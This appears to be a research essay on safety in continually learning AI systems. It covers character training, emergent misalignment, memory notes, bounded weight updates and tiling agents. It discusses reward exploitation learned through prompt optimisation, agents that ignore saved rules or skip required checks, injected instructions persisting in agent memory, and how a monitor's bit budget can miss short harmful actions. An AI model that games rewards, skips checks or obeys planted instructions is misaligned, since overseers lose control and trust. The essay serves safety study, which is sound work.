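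The five-hour cycle that Jackson and colleagues describe for Cursor's coding model has no final stage of character training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving a model a small amount of character training every day before the developer releases the new version. The developer would then again choose the last training the model receives.

Character training could limit drift even if each session undid only part of it. Suppose every update makes a model dishonest in another 1% of cases, and the character training that follows removes a fifth of the accumulated increase. The increase then levels off at 4 percentage points, or at 19 if the training removes only a twentieth. But any kind of change that the training doesn't affect would keep accumulating.

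The closest test is still Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's replay of 500 safety examples, which covered three rounds and measured refusals, not character. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes a more general aim, continual alignment, which means training a model to satisfy people's current preferences while penalising departures from its earlier, validated behaviour. The penalty still allows deliberate changes, for instance when a law changes. As with drift limits, departures should be measured from the tested version.

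Cost is a serious objection. Chan argues that reinforcement learning after pre-training is too expensive for developers to repeat continually. A short daily session would be far cheaper, but nobody has shown it would be enough. Chan also cites a researcher who turned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b back into something like a base model by training it on a small amount of web text. If an assistant's character is that easy to remove, learning from ordinary use might weaken it faster than a short session could restore it.

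Repeated sessions could also have side effects. *Side Effects of Character Training* tested a set of character-trained models against one another's constitutions as well as their own. Most acquired the character their developers intended, but a constitution that makes a model more caring might also make it less frank. A small side effect like this could grow over hundreds of sessions.

Researchers also have to decide who should write the training examples. *A list of research directions in character training* argues that a model with good values should train on its own writing, because this preserves the link between its motives and its conduct. If the model is only pretending to be good, training on its own writing might strengthen the pretence, so another model's writing would be safer. After a model has been learning for months, its developer may not know which case applies. One option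 is to have the version tested before release write the examples, since the developer knows most about that version.

A useful experiment would alternate ordinary work with character training for at least a hundred rounds, then compare the resulting model with a copy that did only the work. It should measure honesty and restraint as well as refusals. If both changed equally, repeated character training would have failed, but developers would still learn how much character their ordinary models lose in later training.

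### How lessons spread to the rest of a model

Repeated character training would be easier if developers knew which kinds of training were likely to damage a model's character. In a 2026 interview with Qureshi, Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, said his leading explanation for emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning sometimes changes a model's idea of the character it is playing. A model trained to write insecure code without warning users may come to act like an assistant that harms people. This would explain why training on the same code did not have that effect when the users in the examples asked for it for a security class.

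Evans also thinks stronger models are more vulnerable to this. If he is right, experiments on small models will tend to underestimate the danger, and developers will have to repeat the important ones at close to full scale.

One possible remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction to produce the bad behaviour during training and removes that instruction before release. The model can learn the behaviour as a response to the instruction, which makes its general character less likely to change. *Concrete Research Ideas on AI Personas* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2026) proposes applying the method example by example to data that could damage a model's character. In a system that learns from customers, a monitor would first have to recognise such data.

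Inoculation prompting has limits even when the developer controls the data. *Objective Matters* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems and measured its agreement with statements that express narcissism, manipulativeness or callousness. After short or medium training, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. After longer training, inoculation prompting still protected refusals against hostile prompts, but the model's character drifted about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. A test of refusals alone would have missed this drift. Methods that also held the model close to its original predictions, or contrasted good answers with bad ones, caused less drift.

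Small programmes already support some of this work. Warncke and colleagues published their ideas through the Center on Long-Term Risk and are mentoring several projects on inoculation prompting. The results would keep most of their value even if weights stayed frozen after release, because every developer has to choose training data.

### Models built with conflicting goals

Researchers could use model organisms to run the earlier experiment on agents with conflicting values. They could train a model to prioritize its users' wishes in office work and the prevention of suffering in medical work, then assign it hospital administration, where both goals apply, and let it reason about the trade-off. Some copies could keep their conclusions as notes while others are trained on them. Comparing the two groups would show whether a revised aim spreads further into unrelated work through weight changes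 than through notes.

Another design follows a single lesson more closely. An agent makes a decision in which two values conflict, sees the outcome and writes down what it should do differently. It then invents more cases in which it applies this lesson, and the researchers fine-tune it on them. They can then check whether it learned a narrow exception or began to treat one value as generally more important.

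Researchers would need a different experiment to study changes in a model's concepts. Some language models were trained only on text written before a certain date, so researchers could teach one a later philosophical idea and see whether its judgements changed. They could also fine-tune a current model on invented reports of a newly discovered animal, then test whether the model gave that animal the same moral weight as familiar ones.

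*A list of research directions in character training* proposes a test that takes less compute because it needs no fine-tuning. A model is given a constitution and may revise it. A fresh copy of the model then gets the revised version, and the process repeats until a copy makes no changes. A constitution that stops changing after a few rounds, with its main values intact, would be a better starting point for an agent that reflects on its goals. But a model's edits to a document may not predict how it would act when doing tasks, so researchers would also need to test its behavior.

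In all these experiments, researchers chose the goals and often made them unusually simple. A failure would show that a system's aims can change, but not how often this would happen in a well-trained assistant. The evidence would be stronger if the effect persisted despite thorough character training, or was larger in more capable models.

### Lessons in text and lessons in weights

Text-based learning has improved enough to compete with reinforcement learning on some tasks. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model reads accounts of earlier attempts and rewrites the instructions for the next ones. Reinforcement learning often needs thousands of attempts to teach a new task, partly because it learns from scores, which contain much less information than written accounts.

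Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA, a prompt optimiser, to test whether bad lessons are visible when a model learns through text. They gave a model tasks with faulty rewards that it could exploit. The optimised instructions described the exploits in plain language, so a person could delete those passages and keep the useful advice. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* contrasts this with reading a model's reasoning, which reveals a strategy only when a task calls for it. The instructions contain the learned strategies in one place, including those for rare situations.

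Text is also quicker to change. *Membrane* (2026) studied a filter that learns to recognise attacks on AI agents. Saving a lesson as text took one call to a language model, whereas fine-tuning the filter required training, redeployment and tests for new faults. The text-based filter did better on a kind of attack that neither version had seen, although the ranking differed in another comparison. Fine-tuning on a few attacks also changed how the filter judged unrelated requests.

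Changed facts are a harder test. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters had to learn 500 facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. GEPA did best on the changed facts by writing them into the model's instructions, but it scored only 0.18 and 0.24 out of 1 in two of the months. With every weight-based method except reinforcement learning, performance on changed and unchanged facts moved in opposite directions.

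Notes also outlast the model that wrote them. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that two models could use each other's memories on tasks that neither could do unaided. A company can therefore replace its model without losing what its agents have learned, but harmful lessons may also survive. Both a thief and the agent itself could easily copy the files.

Readable notes can also be attacked. If an agent even once saves a false instruction that someone planted in a web page or an email, the instruction may affect hundreds of sessions, long after the page is gone. Attackers can also poison weights through training data, but a memory is easier to reach if the agent decides for itself what to save. The advantage of text is that investigators can search it for the false instruction once they know what to look for.

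People who review the notes that agents write may have a lot to search. If 1,000 agents each write ten notes a day and a person spends 30 seconds on each note, the review takes 83 hours a day, or more than ten full-time jobs. Methods that optimise instructions automatically can add to the text. *PrefPO* found that existing optimisers produced instructions up to 14.7 times as long as the originals, or with 34% repetitive text. Its own method reduced these problems three- to fivefold. It also found that optimisers can exploit flaws in the criteria used to judge them, so even text-based learning can reward the wrong thing.

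Training agents to write better notes could also make the notes harder to read. *Prosaic Continual Learning* warns that its proposed reward for useful notes, which penalizes length, might lead models to develop a dense private shorthand. A developer could show people the same notes and reward the model only if those people could predict what the notes would lead it to do. This would take more human effort and might lower performance.

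### Do agents follow their notes?

A clear note in an agent's memory is useful to an overseer only if the agent acts on it. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) found that agents often ignored or misused summaries of their experience, even when having a memory improved their results. An agent might save the rule "ask before deleting files" and still delete them without asking, so an overseer who read only its memory would think the agent was safer than it was.

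*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) divides the problem into four questions: whether the memory kept a lesson, whether the agent found it, whether the agent used it, and whether it improved the result. In the file example, an investigator would first check whether the rule was still in memory, and then whether the agent had retrieved it before the deletion. Changing the rule and repeating the task would show whether the rule affected the agent's choice. Comparing the agent with a copy that had an empty memory would show whether the memory helped overall.

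Summaries need particular care because agents group unrelated experiences together and draw conclusions that are too broad, according to *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026). Each rewrite starts from the previous one, so small errors build up. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the problems it had built its memory from. Keeping the original records would let a developer trace an error and rebuild the summary, but would require more storage and leave more private data to protect.

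An agent could also test a lesson before saving it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) presents a method that tries to disprove each proposed lesson, because a lesson that helps on one task may contain an unsafe shortcut or be too general. Suppose an agent finishes a task faster by skipping a backup and proposes skipping backups as a lesson. Testing that lesson on a task where the first attempt fails would show why the backup was needed. The method improved the agents' performance and reduced the number of harmful lessons they saved.

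Memory research is the closest of the six programmes to project C. Agents already have memories, and the tests used on them would still apply if a model later moved some of its notes into its weights.

### Keeping learned weights close to the tested model

Some lessons may require changes to a model's weights, and developers could limit what those changes can do. One proposal is to run the tested model alongside the updated one. For each word, software measures how much the two models' predictions differ. If the total difference over a task exceeds a set limit, the tested model takes over.

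Suppose the budget is 20 bits. If the tested model gives a word a probability of 1 in 32 and the learned model gives it a probability of 1, choosing that word uses log₂ 32 = 5 bits. The learned model can make four such choices in a task, while words on which the models agree use almost none of the budget. It would have to depart from the tested model only where its experience matters most, such as in handling a customer's unusual file format.

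The budget's weakness is that a harmful output can be very short. If the tested model would approve a suspicious payment one time in eight, a learned model that always approves it uses only 3 bits of the budget. The budget would prevent a long plan that the tested model would never have written, but dangerous actions, such as those involving payments or passwords, would need separate protection.

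Alternatively, the learned model could write a short list of general instructions, and the tested model could do the work by following them. People could read the list, and keeping it short would limit how much the learned model could influence the result. This would work better for facts and procedures than for skills that are hard to put into words.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also suggests withholding an update until a monitor has approved the output that produced it. If the monitor rejected an output, the system would try again. Harmful outputs that the monitor missed could still change the weights. The monitor's decisions would also have to stay hidden from the system.

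These methods would lose much of their purpose if weights stayed frozen, although some could make customers' fine-tuning safer. As with project B, the best time to develop them depends more on the forecast. Small experiments could begin now, because systems that update their weights from live use already exist. *CLaaS* (2026) collects an agent's conversations and rewards, trains a small set of added weights in the background, and loads the result into the running model.

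### Agents that approve their successors

Theorists have asked, more abstractly, when an agent that can rewrite itself would keep its aims. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, began to study this in the early 2010s as the problem of tiling agents. A tiling agent approves a successor with the same aims, which approves another, and the name compares this sequence to a row of matching tiles.

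Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action serves its aims, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It will not know in advance what the successor will prove, so it has to trust the successor's proofs in general. If *T* is the formal system in which both reason, the agent needs *T* to prove, for every statement *φ*,

Prov(*φ*) → *φ*

which means that if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that *T* can prove this only for statements it can already prove. The agent therefore cannot give general approval to a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It could approve one that used a weaker system, but that successor would need a still weaker one, and the chain would eventually run out of reasoning power.

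Later work replaced certainty with probability. "Logical Induction", a 2016 paper from the institute, describes an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to trust its own future estimates. This avoids part of the difficulty, but it needs far too much computation for practical use.

A language model that learns from customers' reactions does not choose its next version or prove anything about it. The theory also assumes that someone has stated the system's aims exactly, which nobody can yet do for honesty. It is more relevant to an AI system that deliberately designs its successor, which could happen even if each version had fixed weights. The work needs few people and little computing power, so a small budget could support it even though it is unlikely to help with a real product soon.

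### Is it too early to choose?

Nobody knows which form of continual learning will succeed, so safety work for one design could be wasted. This is a good reason not to build detailed defences for a particular kind of memory network. Research on how to delete bad lessons, or on how they spread, is less likely to be wasted, because those questions will arise for any learning system.

Waiting is also risky because early choices can be hard to reverse. If companies build tools for sharing, searching and correcting written memories, a weight-based system will have to be good enough to justify replacing them. Respondents to the 2026 survey of safety researchers were generally doubtful about influencing the design this way. One argued that if a method is simply better, the many people working on continual learning will find it regardless. That argument is most convincing if the best method is much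 better than the others. If two methods perform about equally well, better tools for one could decide which becomes standard.

Making continual learning safer may also make it arrive sooner and speed up AI development, which is a related worry. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models safe enough for wide release, but it probably also accelerated progress towards more dangerous ones. The lesson-testing method in *When Should Agents Remember?* presents the same dilemma because it improves performance, which gives companies a reason to adopt it but also makes their agents more capable.

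The objection is strongest for new memory designs and weakest for work that adds little ability, such as checking whether an agent obeys its notes. Even a safety test can help developers improve their systems by giving them a target. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking whether companies would soon do each project anyway. If so, doing it first speeds up development only a little, but it also adds little safety unless the researchers include something the companies would have left out.

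### What will developers choose?

Companies will mostly choose what works best, so the case for text-based learning depends partly on its performance. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues made an unusually direct comparison in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026). They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The model attempted each task before learning from it, so its scores measured whether earlier tasks had helped. The text-based versions kept transcripts of earlier attempts in the context window.

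| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| No learning | 28.8% |
| Self-distillation into the weights | 27.1% |
| Reinforcement learning of the weights | 37.0% |
| Best text-based method | 49.4% |
| Best text-based method with reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

Text alone achieved about nine-tenths of the total gain. The last step, from 49.4% to 51.6%, is about as large as the variation between runs, though reinforcement learning raised the average with all four text-based methods. A company might reasonably decide that this gain doesn't justify the expense of testing new weights.

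The text-based agents also began to skip checks that each new task required. They stopped looking up things they already knew, which saved time, but on the database tasks they increasingly submitted answers without first running a query. Adding reinforcement learning gradually restored the queries while preserving most of the time savings elsewhere. Weight-based learning can therefore make an agent more careful, at least when the reward depends on a correct answer.

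Each series had only 21 to 44 tasks, all of which a computer could grade. Weight changes might matter more over thousands of tasks, or for skills that are hard to convey in transcripts. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite a comparison by the developers of *CLaaS* in which weight updates did better than text on a difficult instruction-following task. Investors are supporting both approaches. Noeri, a start-up that has raised $110 million, plans to build specialised models that keep learning after release.

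Safety researchers are unlikely to persuade companies to give up weight-based learning if it has a large advantage, but they could make text-based learning good enough that the advantage is small. If weight-based learning still proves much better, some developers of open models will probably release it without firm limits, which would put pressure on more cautious companies. Work on bounded updates would then be much more valuable.

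### If weights stay frozen

Frozen models may remain the norm for years. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that a customer who changes a model's weights has to repeat the work whenever a better model comes out. Frequent releases therefore make such changes less attractive, even if the technical problems are solved.

If weights stay frozen after release, project A would keep its full value and work on bounded weights would lose most of its value. Research on memory would lose much less, because agents with frozen weights would still accumulate years of notes. Ding and colleagues found that when an assistant's manner changed during a long coding session, the change often persisted after software replaced the session with a summary. A developer who wanted to prevent such changes would need to know what the summary had preserved, even though the model's weights had not changed.
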